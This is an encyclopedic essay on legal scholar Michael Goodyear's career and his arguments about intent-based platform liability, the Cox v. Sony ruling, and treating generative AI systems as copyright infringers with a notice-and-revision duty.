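# Michael Goodyear: career and scholarship on copyright, online platforms and generative AI

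## Career and legal background

Michael P. Goodyear is an American legal scholar who writes about copyright, trademark and the liability of technology companies. He practiced at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, then taught at New York University School of Law, and is now an Associate Professor at New York Law School, a separate institution. His recent work develops arguments about intent as the test of a platform's liability for its users, the AI system itself as a copyright infringer, and a duty of platforms to remove deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people).

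Goodyear's current post is at New York Law School, as his Lawfare and King's College London pages show. His Tech Policy Press and University of Milan pages still list his NYU title, which was correct until 2025.

### Education and practice

Goodyear graduated from the University of Chicago in 2016 with a bachelor's degree in History and Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations, and earned a law degree (J.D.) at the University of Michigan in 2020. At Chicago he studied Greek and Turkish history, according to Egyptian Streets' *Michael Goodyear* page. The years of his degrees come from the author's note to *Synchronizing Copyright and Technology* (2022), an early article of his on music copyright.

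Goodyear's student writing drew more on his first degree than his second. E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists two pieces from 2018. The April piece covered Turkey's capture of Afrin, in northern Syria, from the Kurdish militia known as the YPG, and the resulting damage to relations between Turkey and the United States. The June piece proposed a negotiated compromise between the two governments and the SDF, the Kurdish-led force that the United States backed. He also published in Le Monde diplomatique, the Michigan Journal of International Law and, according to International Policy Digest, The Medieval Magazine. He was writing about technology law by May 2020, when *The Dark Side of Videoconferencing* (Goodyear, 2020) discussed Zoom's privacy problems and the patchwork of American data privacy law.

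Goodyear's first job as a lawyer was at Weil. According to the Engelberg Center's *Michael Goodyear* page, he worked in the firm's Complex Commercial Litigation and Intellectual Property & Media practice groups, where he litigated intellectual property cases and advised technology companies. The page lists Meta, Alibaba, Samsung, eBay and Pinterest among the clients. He graduated in 2020 and was at NYU by 2023, so he worked at Weil for at most about three years.

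Goodyear's brief legal practice covered almost the same ground as his later scholarship. According to Lawfare, he represented social media and e-commerce platforms on the legal risks of user-generated content. His clients were on the platform's side when a copyright owner seeks damages from a platform over a user's infringing post. This background is relevant when he proposes a rule that would relieve a platform of liability, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong, and many scholars who never had such clients share his worry about excessive liability.

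### NYU and New York Law School

Goodyear was an Acting Assistant Professor of Lawyering at NYU. In Lawyering, a first-year course at the law school, students research and write, interview clients, negotiate and argue in simulated cases. Its teachers hold fixed-term posts off the tenure track, and many use the time to publish enough to compete for a permanent job elsewhere. Goodyear was also a fellow of the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy, NYU's research center for intellectual property, from 2023 to 2025. The University of Milan lists him as a fellow of its center for law and the information society over the same years.

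Two other scholars' careers show how this route can lead to a professorship. Beerdsen held the same NYU job from 2019 to 2022, teaching only Lawyering, and then became an assistant professor at Temple University (Beerdsen 2024). Jacob Noti-Victor, another copyright scholar, held the same two NYU posts as Goodyear from 2018 to 2020. According to his profile on the academic repository bepress, he spent a year at Albany Law School and a year at Rutgers before joining Cardozo School of Law in 2022. He became a full professor there in 2025 (Noti-Victor 2026). These two successful cases are little evidence of how often the route leads to a professorship.

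Goodyear moved from NYU to New York Law School in 2025. *Infringing Information Architectures* (Goodyear, 2025), the April article that set out his theory of platform liability, still listed him at NYU, but he had moved by August.

### Writing before generative AI

The 2022 article on music is the earliest one that bears directly on the AI work. It examines the synchronization right, or sync right, which is the right to use music in timed relation with moving images. Because of this right, a film producer needs permission to use a song in a scene. Judges derived it from two rights in the Copyright Act, the right to reproduce a work and the right to make new works based on it. Goodyear found fewer than two dozen cases that did more than briefly mention sync licenses, and the courts had mostly limited the right to films, television and similar media.

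The pandemic moved DJs, fitness instructors and pub quizzes onto Instagram, YouTube and Twitch, which raised the question of whether each of them now needed a sync license. This mattered because sync licenses are the only wholly unregulated part of music copyright. An owner can name any price, take any amount of time to answer, or refuse.

Goodyear proposed a two-part test, drawn from the existing cases. A use would fall under the sync right only if it (1) reproduced the music in an audiovisual work and (2) played it in timed relation to the moving images. Almost any video with a soundtrack meets the first requirement, so the limit on the right has to come from the second, which he complained that courts and commentators had almost completely ignored. He called the second requirement "intent-driven". People synchronize music to create a specific effect or mood, so a court would look for signs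 that the creator had matched the particular song to the particular images. A director who cues a song to a car chase has plainly done this, while someone who streams with the radio on in the background probably hasn't.

The test might help the streamer less than it seems. A saved video of the stream still contains a copy of the song, and the ordinary reproduction right covers that copy whether or not anyone calls it a sync use. The test would help most where the streamer or the site already has some other music license and the only open question is whether it also needs a sync license.

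Goodyear's method shaped his later work more than the test did. He began from the position that copyright exists mainly to spread knowledge and that paying authors is a means to that end. He then reviewed how courts and Congress had adapted copyright to earlier technologies, looking in the old decisions for a principle that would fit the new one. He uses the same method in his work on platforms. Readers who think copyright is primarily about what authors are owed will disagree with his starting point, before they consider any of the history. His focus also shifts from the intent of the person who made the video, in the sync article, to the intent of the company that hosts it, in the later work on platforms.

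His best-documented early project is about trademarks. Federal law used to bar the registration of marks that disparaged people and marks that were "immoral" or "scandalous". The bar on disparaging marks applied to groups that wanted to reclaim a slur as well as people who wanted to use one as an insult. The San Francisco motorcycle group Dykes on Bikes went through a fourteen-year legal battle over its name. The Supreme Court struck down the bar on disparaging marks in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) and the bar on immoral or scandalous ones in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), and many people expected a large number of hateful marks to be registered. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal had suggested in 2019 that offensive marks aimed at minorities were more likely to serve hate speech than reclamation.

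In *Queer Trademarks*, Goodyear (2024) collected 144 trademark applications containing LGBTQ+ slurs from a nine-year period spanning the *Tam* ruling and tried to determine what each applicant meant by the word. Applications more than doubled after the ruling, and he found none that used a slur to disparage. An earlier study by Vicki Huang found a similar but weaker pattern for racial slurs, with affirming uses by members of the group outnumbering disparaging ones.

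The article's abstract calls the marks "unanimously affirming", which slightly overstates the data, because Goodyear could not determine the intent behind some applications. Alt Legal's *Pride Overcoming Prejudice* (2025), an account of a conference session he moderated, reports that he considered 114 of the 144 to be genuine attempts at reclamation. The other 30, about a fifth, are presumably the unclear ones. A safer claim is that he found no hateful applications, which is still surprising.

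At the same session he offered several explanations. Acceptance of LGBTQ+ people had grown, hateful brands have little commercial appeal, and there was no tradition of anti-gay brands to match the long history of racial ones. Even after both rulings, the trademark office can also refuse a mark that does not tell buyers who made the goods, so someone who only wants to publish an insult will struggle to register it. We can't tell from the count which of these explanations is right, and if the main reason was growing acceptance, the result could reverse. Goodyear claimed it only for the short term. Trademark lawyers noticed the article, and The TTABlog's *Recommended Reading* (2024) called its analysis enlightening. He has continued to work on the subject through Queering Private Law, a research project listed at King's College London, and his article on deepfakes also considers who controls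 the marks of a person's identity.

The third piece, about blockchains, contains nearly all of his later theory of platforms. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger whose entries generally cannot be changed or deleted. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry in such a ledger, usually linked to something like a piece of digital art. In March 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office reported to a Senate subcommittee that existing law could deal with NFTs. Goodyear (2024), in *Intellectual Property's NFT Gap*, found the report lackluster and said it barely addressed the hard case.

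Online copyright enforcement depends on platforms removing specific infringing uploads once they learn of them, which usually resolves the matter. This mostly works for many NFTs, because the token only links to a picture stored elsewhere, and whoever stores the picture can remove it. But some tokens store the picture in the ledger itself. OpenSea, a large NFT marketplace, can remove such an item from its listings but cannot delete it from the blockchain. Whoever hosts the blockchain then knowingly continues to host an infringing copy that they cannot remove. Goodyear feared that liability for such copies would discourage the art trade and other uses of blockchain, such as secure medical records.

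Goodyear asked what the platform could have done. Courts had used several tests for when a service contributes to a user's infringement. One test was whether the service had supplied the "site and facilities". Goodyear preferred another, which was whether it had failed to take "simple measures" once it knew of the infringement. Under that test, an NFT platform would have to stop displaying the image, and might have to "burn" the token by sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. But ordinarily only a token's holder can send it anywhere, so a marketplace that doesn't hold the token can't burn it, and even a burned token leaves the image in the ledger's history. Goodyear applies the same principle to generative AI, arguing that a company should be judged by what it did or failed to do after it learned of a particular infringement, and not punished for a built-in trait of the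 technology.

### The copyright terms

All of this depends on a few legal terms, which one example can introduce. Suppose a user uploads a hit song to a video site without permission.

The user has committed direct infringement, which means doing something without permission that the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying a work. This is true even if the user sincerely believed that the song was free to use, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

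The copyright owner may prefer to sue the site, which has more money and is easier to find. If the site did not do the copying itself, the claim has to rest on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed. One of its two forms, vicarious liability, applies where the site has the right and ability to control the infringement and gets a direct financial benefit from it, even if the site didn't know about it. A site that can remove any video and earns money from the infringing one may therefore be liable, though lawyers disagree about when general advertising income counts as a direct benefit.

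Contributory infringement makes a site liable for its own part in what a user did. As Goodyear stated the rule in 2024, the site had to know of the specific infringement and materially contribute to it, so a site that received a complaint about a song and left it up risked liability. The Supreme Court narrowed this form of liability in March 2026, so the 2024 wording is no longer a reliable statement of the law.

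The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbor that limits an online service's copyright liability if the service meets certain conditions. To keep this protection, a site must promptly remove allegedly infringing material when the copyright owner sends a notice identifying it. The site must also act if it learns of infringement in some other way, and it needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The safe harbor does not protect the user who posted the material. A site that ignores a notice loses its protection, but the copyright owner still has to prove vicarious or contributory liability.

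Platforms are so careful about the shield because of the money at stake. Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss. Goodyear gives the maximum as $150,000 per infringement, but the statute sets damages per work and reserves that figure for willful infringement. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work. A large site could easily afford the maximum for one song, but damages for ten thousand songs would be $7.5 million at the bottom of the usual range and $1.5 billion at the willful maximum.

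## Intent as the test of platform liability

Goodyear's sync test and NFT proposal each dealt with one technology. *Infringing Information Architectures*, drafted by March 2024 and published in the UC Davis Law Review in April 2025, argues that, whatever the technology, courts should look to a company's intent when deciding whether it is liable for its users' copyright infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court also made intent the test for contributory infringement, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, but defined it much more narrowly than Goodyear had. The two definitions lead to opposite results in a very common dispute, where a site learns of a pirated song and leaves it up.

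### Goodyear's theory

Goodyear writes about information architectures, his term for systems that help people store and share data and content, such as Netflix, Hulu, Instagram and TikTok. New information architectures have caused copyright disputes since the printing press, and copyright owners traditionally accused their providers and users of direct infringement. Goodyear argues that almost fifty years ago, owners started to make a much broader claim, that the provider should be secondarily liable for all its users' infringements. He calls this an architectural infringement claim.

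The timing fits the lawsuit over Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder, which Universal and Disney filed before 1978. Secondary liability is older. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the Supreme Court's cases on it back to 1911, when the Court held the film company Kalem liable because theaters were showing its unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur*. Kalem had filmed that particular novel and advertised the result, whereas Sony sold a machine that could record any program and did not know what each buyer taped. Winning a case like Kalem's stops one film, but winning an architectural claim may force a provider to withdraw the whole system, including its lawful uses, which is a good reason to treat these claims as a separate problem.

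Goodyear's solution depends on an unusual definition of intent as an actor's "action or inaction, once aware of a particular alleged infringement," if that conduct is "substantially certain to facilitate or further the infringement". A provider that has received a specific complaint therefore has intent if its response, or failure to respond, will almost certainly help the infringement, whether or not it wanted that result. Knowing only that some users infringe isn't enough, because the provider must be aware of a particular alleged infringement.

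Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, uses the same phrase. In tort, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Intellectual Property Law Scholars in Support of Petitioners*, filed with the Supreme Court on Cox's side, Yen and Heymann (2025) accepted this definition but added that knowledge counts as intent only in a narrow range of cases. Goodyear's version also goes further than the usual tort rule, which covers a person who acts knowing what the act will cause, because he includes a person who does nothing. This matters for platforms because the usual complaint against them is that they left something up.

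In his 2024 draft, Goodyear described intent as "the framework" that courts and Congress had used to update the law, and called it undiscovered. In the published version, he called intent a "hidden polestar" and described changes based on it as an "additional path" for the law. He was right to narrow the claim, because the history better supports the more modest version.

### Sony, Grokster and the safe harbor

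That history consists mainly of two Supreme Court decisions and a statute. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the studios argued that Sony was liable for supplying the Betamax recorder, which people were using to copy broadcasts. The Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law, under which selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The Betamax had such a use because people could record a program at home to watch later, which the Court held was fair use. Some copyright owners also didn't object to home recording, including the children's television host Mr. Rogers, who testified that he was happy for families to record his show.

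Goodyear's definition leads to the same result, because Sony had no dealings with its buyers after the sale and so never learned of a particular recording that it could have helped or hindered. But the 1984 rule depended on what the machine could do. The Court recast it as a rule about intent in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005).

Grokster and StreamCast distributed software for swapping files directly between users' computers. Their predecessor, Napster, had kept a central index of files and had shut down when it could not comply with a court order. Grokster and StreamCast kept no such index and had no control over the software once people had it. An appeals court ruled for them because the software had lawful uses. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The companies had tried to attract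 former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court cautioned that the failure to filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

*Grokster* supports Goodyear's view that intent matters, but it doesn't fit his definition very well. The companies were at fault for promoting infringement in general, whether or not they knew of any particular file. The Court also said that merely knowing of actual infringing uses would not have made them liable. A defender of Goodyear could correctly reply that Grokster couldn't have acted on such knowledge, but then the decision is of little help in judging companies that can.

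The statutory safe harbor is much better evidence for Goodyear, because its knowledge requirement is nearly the same as his definition. A host must remove material if it knows of an infringement or of facts that make one apparent. But because it has no duty to monitor its users, courts have required knowledge of specific infringing material.

Courts then brought similar reasoning into contributory infringement. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used the simple-measures test that Goodyear later favored for NFTs. Intent explains a good deal about how the law came to treat hosts, but it has little to do with other parts of the safe harbor, such as the condition that a site must not profit directly from infringement that it can control.

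Goodyear wants courts to apply the same idea to generative AI and blockchain. If some users of an image generator produce pictures that infringe copyright, an architectural claim would hold the developer liable for all of those pictures because it built the generator. Goodyear would instead look at how the developer responded to the infringements it knew about. He later worked out what that response should be and called it notice-and-revision.

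Read literally, the definition covers a blockchain host that learns of an infringing picture it can't delete, because its continued hosting is substantially certain to further the infringement. Goodyear wanted to protect such hosts. He could fix the definition by counting inaction only where the provider could have taken some reasonable step, as the simple-measures test does.

### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts allegedly used to infringe copyright by sharing music through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with requests to stop and was supposed to end with closing the account. Over those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying. In an earlier case, an appeals court held that Cox's policy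 was too weak to qualify for the safe harbor.

The labels sued in 2018, and a federal jury in Virginia ruled against Cox in 2019 (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The jury found willful contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $99,830 per work. Without the finding of willfulness, it could have awarded at most $30,000 per work, or about $300 million in total.

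In 2024, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox didn't profit directly from the infringement. The court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing because it didn't want to lose their fees. It also ordered a new trial on damages.

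All nine justices sided with Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts.
2. The provider offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

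Thomas drew one ground for liability, inducing infringement, from *Grokster* and another, tailoring a service to infringement, from *Sony*. Cox had done neither. It had warned and suspended infringing subscribers, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas ruled out liability based solely on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it", a line quoted at the top of IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Knowledge and insufficient action are the two main elements of Goodyear's definition.

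Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit to two kinds of proof. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, an older form of liability for people who intentionally help someone else commit a wrong. She wrote that a court can sometimes infer that intent when a person knows that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" and goes ahead anyway. Her view is close to Goodyear's.

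It still didn't help the record labels. Sotomayor pointed out that after several notices about a family's connection, Cox would know that someone was likely to infringe again but would not know who. The infringer might even be a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about the connections it supplied to hospitals, university housing or smaller internet companies.

Goodyear's own test might also have cleared Cox. By the time Cox received a notice, the file transfer was over, so Cox could no longer further it. The labels would have had to argue that Cox was substantially certain to further the *next* infringement on the same account. The Fourth Circuit treated that certainty as established, but only because Cox had not disputed it in the trial court.

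### A provider that ignores a notice

A site that hosts its users' uploads is in a different position, because the infringing file is still there when the notice arrives. Suppose a video site with millions of lawful videos receives a notice about one pirated song. An employee listens to the song, agrees that it infringes, and leaves it up. The site has never encouraged piracy, but it has lost the safe harbor for that song because it ignored the notice.

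Under Goodyear's definition, the site has the required intent because it knew of a particular infringement and, by leaving the song up, was substantially certain to help more people play or copy it. Sotomayor's approach would probably produce the same result, although the site could argue that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act.

Under the majority's rule, the site is not contributorily liable. It didn't induce anyone to upload the song, and a service with millions of lawful videos is not tailored to infringement. More notices would make no difference, because they only add to what the site knows. This is a large change. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues observe in a commentary for the Trademark Reporter that, until *Cox*, online platforms had assumed that failing to act on known infringement could make them liable.

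The site would still be unwise to ignore the notice. The song's owner could sue for vicarious infringement, which requires no intent, or try to show that the site infringed directly, since the copy was on its servers. Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing material after notice because the safe harbor protects them against both claims.

Lower courts may also decline to apply *Cox* to hosts. The case concerned internet access, although Thomas's rule, read literally, covers all service providers, including video sites. Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous. The official comments to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.21 Secondary Liability* now quote the *Cox* standard alongside older cases about simple measures. In April 2026, the Supreme Court vacated a ruling against Grande, another access provider, and told the appeals court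 to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*.

Trademark law is still close to Goodyear's view. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a company is liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows is infringing a trademark. A marketplace that ignores a complaint could therefore be liable for a counterfeit handbag but not for a pirated print. Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will use *Cox* to attack the *Inwood* rule, and it's hard to see why trademark and copyright law should continue to differ so much on this point.

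### How scholars received the ruling

Cotropia and Gibson (2026) offer the most favorable academic reading of the decision. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, they call it a "welcome corrective" and regard its faults as matters of execution. In a longer article, they argue that what matters is whether a provider can stop infringement without stopping lawful uses. Sony could not do this with the Betamax, and an access provider can't do it reliably because it can't tell infringing transmissions from lawful ones, but YouTube can look at a video and take it down.

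This defense of *Cox* would make the host in the worked case liable again, as Goodyear's definition does, but it is hard to find in the opinion. Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, likes the principle but credits it to Cotropia and Gibson's reading of the subtext, since Thomas explained very little. Sprigman also faults the Court for mishandling intent and for treating alike conduct that most people would blame to very different degrees.

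Even scholars who wanted Cox to win were unhappy with the reasoning. Laura Heymann, who co-wrote the brief supporting Cox, agreed with the result and the focus on intent. But in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), she complained that the Court had ignored decades of lower-court decisions. Hundreds of courts had followed *Gershwin*, a 1971 ruling that made a party liable for knowingly and materially contributing to infringement, and Thomas didn't mention it. Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach, but grants that the majority's rule is clear and should be fairly easy to apply. Goldstein was harsher in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* (2026), calling the decision "ill-considered" and bad for both copyright owners and users.

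Wolff (2025), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Intellectual Property Law Scholars in Support of Respondents*, warned on behalf of scholars supporting Sony that Congress built the safe harbor statute on the *Gershwin* rule, and that Cox's theory would leave it without effect. Sotomayor similarly objected that, under the majority's rule, an access provider that isn't liable for ignoring infringement has little need for a safe harbor. Thomas replied that the statute only creates defenses, and that failing to qualify for one doesn't make a company liable. He was right about the text, but this doesn't explain why Congress would have offered companies protection they didn't need. The ruling is awkward for Goodyear because the safe harbor was his best evidence that the law already treated inaction after notice as a kind of intent.

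The decision also affects the newer technologies he had in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the decision makes it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users generate. Congress could change this by defining contributory infringement itself, as it has done for patents, though Ochoa doubts that it could agree on a definition.

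Goodyear took no public side while the case was pending. SCOTUSblog's docket for *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists no brief filed in his own name, although groups of scholars filed on both sides. As guest editor of an issue of the Trademark Reporter in late 2025, he mentioned the case in *Emerging IP Enforcement in Online Markets and Digital Spaces* (Goodyear, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), but only to note that the scope of contributory liability was before the Court.

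One article that he chose for that issue challenges his theory more deeply than *Cox* does. In it, Felix Wu argues that secondary copyright liability already focuses too much on fault and the defendant's state of mind. Patent cases usually involve a company that targets a particular invention, while copyright cases usually involve a general-purpose service. Wu would therefore ask which rules deter infringement without deterring too much else. He suggests requiring services to remove material only when it is an exact copy or when removal is reasonable, and abolishing statutory damages for secondary infringement. Without statutory damages, the labels suing Cox would have had to prove their actual losses, and Goodyear would have much less reason to fear that huge damages will stifle new technology, however courts defined intent.

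## The AI system as copyright infringer

Goodyear's theory of platforms assumes that somebody other than the platform, usually a user, has infringed directly. With generative AI that may not be true, because a chatbot can produce infringing text that neither its user nor its developer wanted. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, Goodyear (2024) argues that the law should treat the AI system itself as the infringer in such cases.

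The essay's example is Shane, a 21-year-old student who wants to write a song for his boyfriend. He asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the lyrics to a love song. He sets them to music and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. Shane hasn't noticed that the lyrics are similar to those of "Love Story," Taylor Swift's 2008 hit. He asked only for a generic love song, and Anthropic had probably tried to prevent this kind of output.

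Most copyright lawsuits over generative AI were then about training, and whether developers may copy works for it without permission. Goodyear asks who should answer for the outputs. He calls infringement carried out through generative AI "artificial infringement", and his argument about it has three premises:

1. Direct infringement requires volition, so the direct infringer is whoever caused the copying.
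2. When an AI system produces an infringing output, usually neither the user nor the developer has acted with volition.
3. The system itself determines the expression in the output.

He concludes that the law should make the system a legal person and the direct infringer. People and companies would be liable only secondarily, for what they did to help or encourage the infringement.

### What volition means

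Goodyear presents artificial infringement as the third stage in a history of copyright infringement. In the first stage, corporeal infringement, a person copied a painting or a book by hand, so it was clear who had made the copy. In the second, mechanical infringement, a machine and several parties were involved in making the copy, so courts began to ask which party had supplied the volition.

The doctrine comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's writings to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored and passed on the posts. A federal court in California held that Netcom wasn't a direct infringer, because its system copied the posts automatically, without volition. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programs on the company's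 own servers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the customers made the copies, finding volition in "the person who actually presses the button" rather than the machine's owner (quoted in the National Law Review).

Goodyear writes that the courts in such cases found the user to be the infringer. That goes a little too far, since the courts decided only that the provider was not a direct infringer, and recording a program at home may be fair use. But the cases support his first premise, that running an automatic system that makes copies isn't enough for direct infringement.

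Goodyear describes volition as a question of who "willed or caused" the infringement, but willing and causing are different tests. In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin (2025) explains the doctrine as a response to the RAM copy rule, under which a computer makes a copy whenever it loads a work into its memory. Without some limit, every company whose machines handled a pirated file would be an infringer. Goranin reads volition as proximate cause, the ordinary legal requirement that a person's conduct be connected closely enough to a harm to make them liable for it.

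Meyer (2025) argues for the same reading and says that volition is not a mental state of willing or choosing. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), the Second Circuit declined to hold the owner of a concert-recording business directly liable because nobody had shown that he pressed the button himself. Meyer criticizes this "button test" as a dangerous oversimplification.

If Goranin and Meyer are right, much of the support for Goodyear's second premise is irrelevant. He stresses that users like Shane don't intend to infringe and that developers try to prevent it, but a person can cause a copy to be made without wanting to. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic is more like a copy shop, which makes copies for its customers, or the owner of a self-service photocopier. Goranin considers both analogies, and neither fits well. Claude runs automatically at the user's command, as a photocopier does,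 but Shane never supplied an original to copy, and "Love Story" reached him through a system that Anthropic had trained.

Goranin also considers how a developer's precautions might affect the analysis, and proposes an instruction to help juries apply the doctrine. Meyer likewise thinks proximate cause depends too much on the facts for a bright-line rule. On this view, a jury might clear one developer and find another liable, so Goodyear can't assume that developers usually lack volition.

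### The user and the developer

Goodyear makes exceptions for bad actors. A user can have volition if they set out to obtain an infringing output or use adversarial techniques to get around the system's safeguards. A developer can have volition if, through malice or bad design, it offers a system that is almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time. He thinks most cases are different because many people contribute to an AI system, most providers try to limit infringing outputs, and most users don't know that an output infringes.

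*Issues in Science and Technology* published two responses together under the title *AI and Copyright Law*. In one, a professor of management and analytics at NYU's School of Professional Studies argues that users should be responsible. The professor reasons that the law has never held a photocopier or a musical instrument responsible for its misuse, and that Shane could have run his lyrics through plagiarism software before he published them. Developers could help by adding automatic warnings, but the main duty would stay with the user.

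This is more convincing about the song Shane posted than about the lyrics Claude wrote, since he couldn't check the lyrics before they existed. But when he recorded and uploaded the song, he copied and performed Swift's words himself, as in Goodyear's corporeal stage. Even if the law held the system responsible for the first copy, it's hard to see why that would excuse Shane for the later ones. His ignorance would reduce the damages but wouldn't clear him. Goodyear's theory would therefore protect Shane fully only if he had kept the lyrics to himself.

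Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* that an output may not be the finished work, because the user can still change it. This argument helps a user who removes the borrowed material, but it helps a developer less, since an unauthorized copy can infringe even if nobody publishes it.

Goodyear gives four reasons for not making users or developers automatically liable for every infringing output. Courts have generally not held a company liable merely for offering a product with substantial lawful uses. The Copyright Office won't register AI outputs because neither the developer nor the user has enough control over the expression, which is also what infringes. Automatic liability could keep new companies out of the market, which would protect rich ones such as OpenAI and Meta. Finally,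 it might not prevent much infringement, because nobody can precisely control the output of a black box.

The worry about new companies is the most persuasive of these, especially given the size of statutory damages. The precedents on lawful uses are less helpful than they look, because *Sony* concerned liability for what customers did with a machine, whereas the claim in direct infringement is that the developer made the copy itself. The point about control is only partly right, because a developer can't predict every output but can change how often its system infringes. Goodyear himself mentions filtering prompts and outputs, and reducing how much of any one piece of training data the system reproduces. A company that had to pay for every infringing output would have a strong reason to do more of this.

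In the other response, a law professor at the University of Texas agrees with Goodyear, for economic reasons, that automatic liability would be a mistake. Measures that block infringing outputs also block some lawful ones. Developers receive only a small part of the benefit the public gets from lawful uses, so if they had to pay for all the infringement, they might block more than they should.

### The system as a legal person

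Goodyear's third premise comes from authorship law. He interprets the Copyright Office's refusals to register AI-generated works as a finding that the system creates the expression, and infers that the system should be responsible when that expression infringes.

The inference is doubtful, because authorship depends on who contributed something original, whereas infringement depends on who copied. Someone who photocopies a page adds nothing original to it but can still infringe. To the extent that Shane's lyrics infringe, the expression in them is Swift's. The system determined which of her words appeared in the output, which establishes where the copying happened but leaves open which person or company should be responsible for it.

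Secondary liability requires someone to have infringed directly, so Goodyear needs the system to be a legal person that can infringe. If Shane and Anthropic both lacked volition and Claude were only a machine, nobody would have infringed directly, and Swift could not hold anyone secondarily liable however badly Anthropic behaved afterward.

Goodyear argues that the law already gives legal personhood to nonhuman entities, including corporations and pet animals. Corporations are legal persons, but American law generally treats pets as property. The Texas professor replies that legal personality in those cases serves to pool resources or to represent interests that others would ignore, and that it would do neither for an AI system. The system has no money, and a judgment against it wouldn't change its behavior. The professor calls the AI legal person a "clever conceptual scarecrow" designed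 to limit developers' liability, and would rather discuss openly what standard developers should meet.

This objection is hard to answer. Goodyear accepts that the system can't pay, and says copyright owners would recover from developers or users through secondary liability. But Congress could create the same liability without making the AI system a legal person, by saying when a developer must pay for an infringing output. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, don't rely on legal personhood. They describe AI systems as risky agents that have no intentions, and would hold the people and organizations that design, train and use them to a standard of reasonable care.

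Treating the AI system as a legal person might even expose developers to more liability than Goodyear wants, because vicarious infringement depends on control and profit. If Claude is the infringer, Anthropic controls it far more closely than a website controls its users, and sells access to it. Anthropic could reply that it can't control individual outputs or, as Cox successfully argued, that a flat subscription fee isn't a direct profit. Goodyear rejects treating the developer as the system's principal, the role an employer has toward an employee, because that would make the developer liable for everything. But he doesn't explain how a court that accepted the system as a legal person would avoid the same result under vicarious liability.

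### Notice-and-revision

Notice-and-revision is the part of the proposal that would affect developers most. A developer that learns of a specific infringing output would have to act to prevent similar ones.

Suppose Swift's music publisher finds Shane's video and sends the lyrics to Anthropic. Anthropic could then add a filter that compares Claude's lyrics with "Love Story" before the user sees them. If it did nothing and Claude later gave another user nearly the same words, Anthropic would be liable for contributory infringement, because it knew about the problem and materially contributed to the second infringement. It would owe nothing for Shane's lyrics, which came before the notice. A developer or user who induced the system to infringe would be liable with or without a notice.

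The duty resembles the one websites have under the safe harbor, but it is harder to carry out. A video site has to remove one file, while Anthropic would have to prevent an open-ended set of future outputs. Goodyear doesn't say how similar those outputs must be to count. A filter for Swift's exact words would miss close paraphrases, and a broader filter might block lawful songs about Romeo and Juliet, characters Swift's song also borrows. Copyright owners would also have trouble sending notices, because chatbot conversations, unlike YouTube videos, are usually private. Swift's publisher would never have learned of the lyrics if Shane had only sung them at home.

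The Texas professor thinks a duty to respond to individual notices is too weak, because developers make design choices that affect the risk of infringement long before anyone complains. The professor proposes a negligence standard, which copyright law currently lacks. Under it, a developer would be liable for infringing outputs if it had failed to take reasonable design precautions. In Shane's case, Anthropic could be liable for the first set of lyrics if it had left out a cheap filter that would have caught them.

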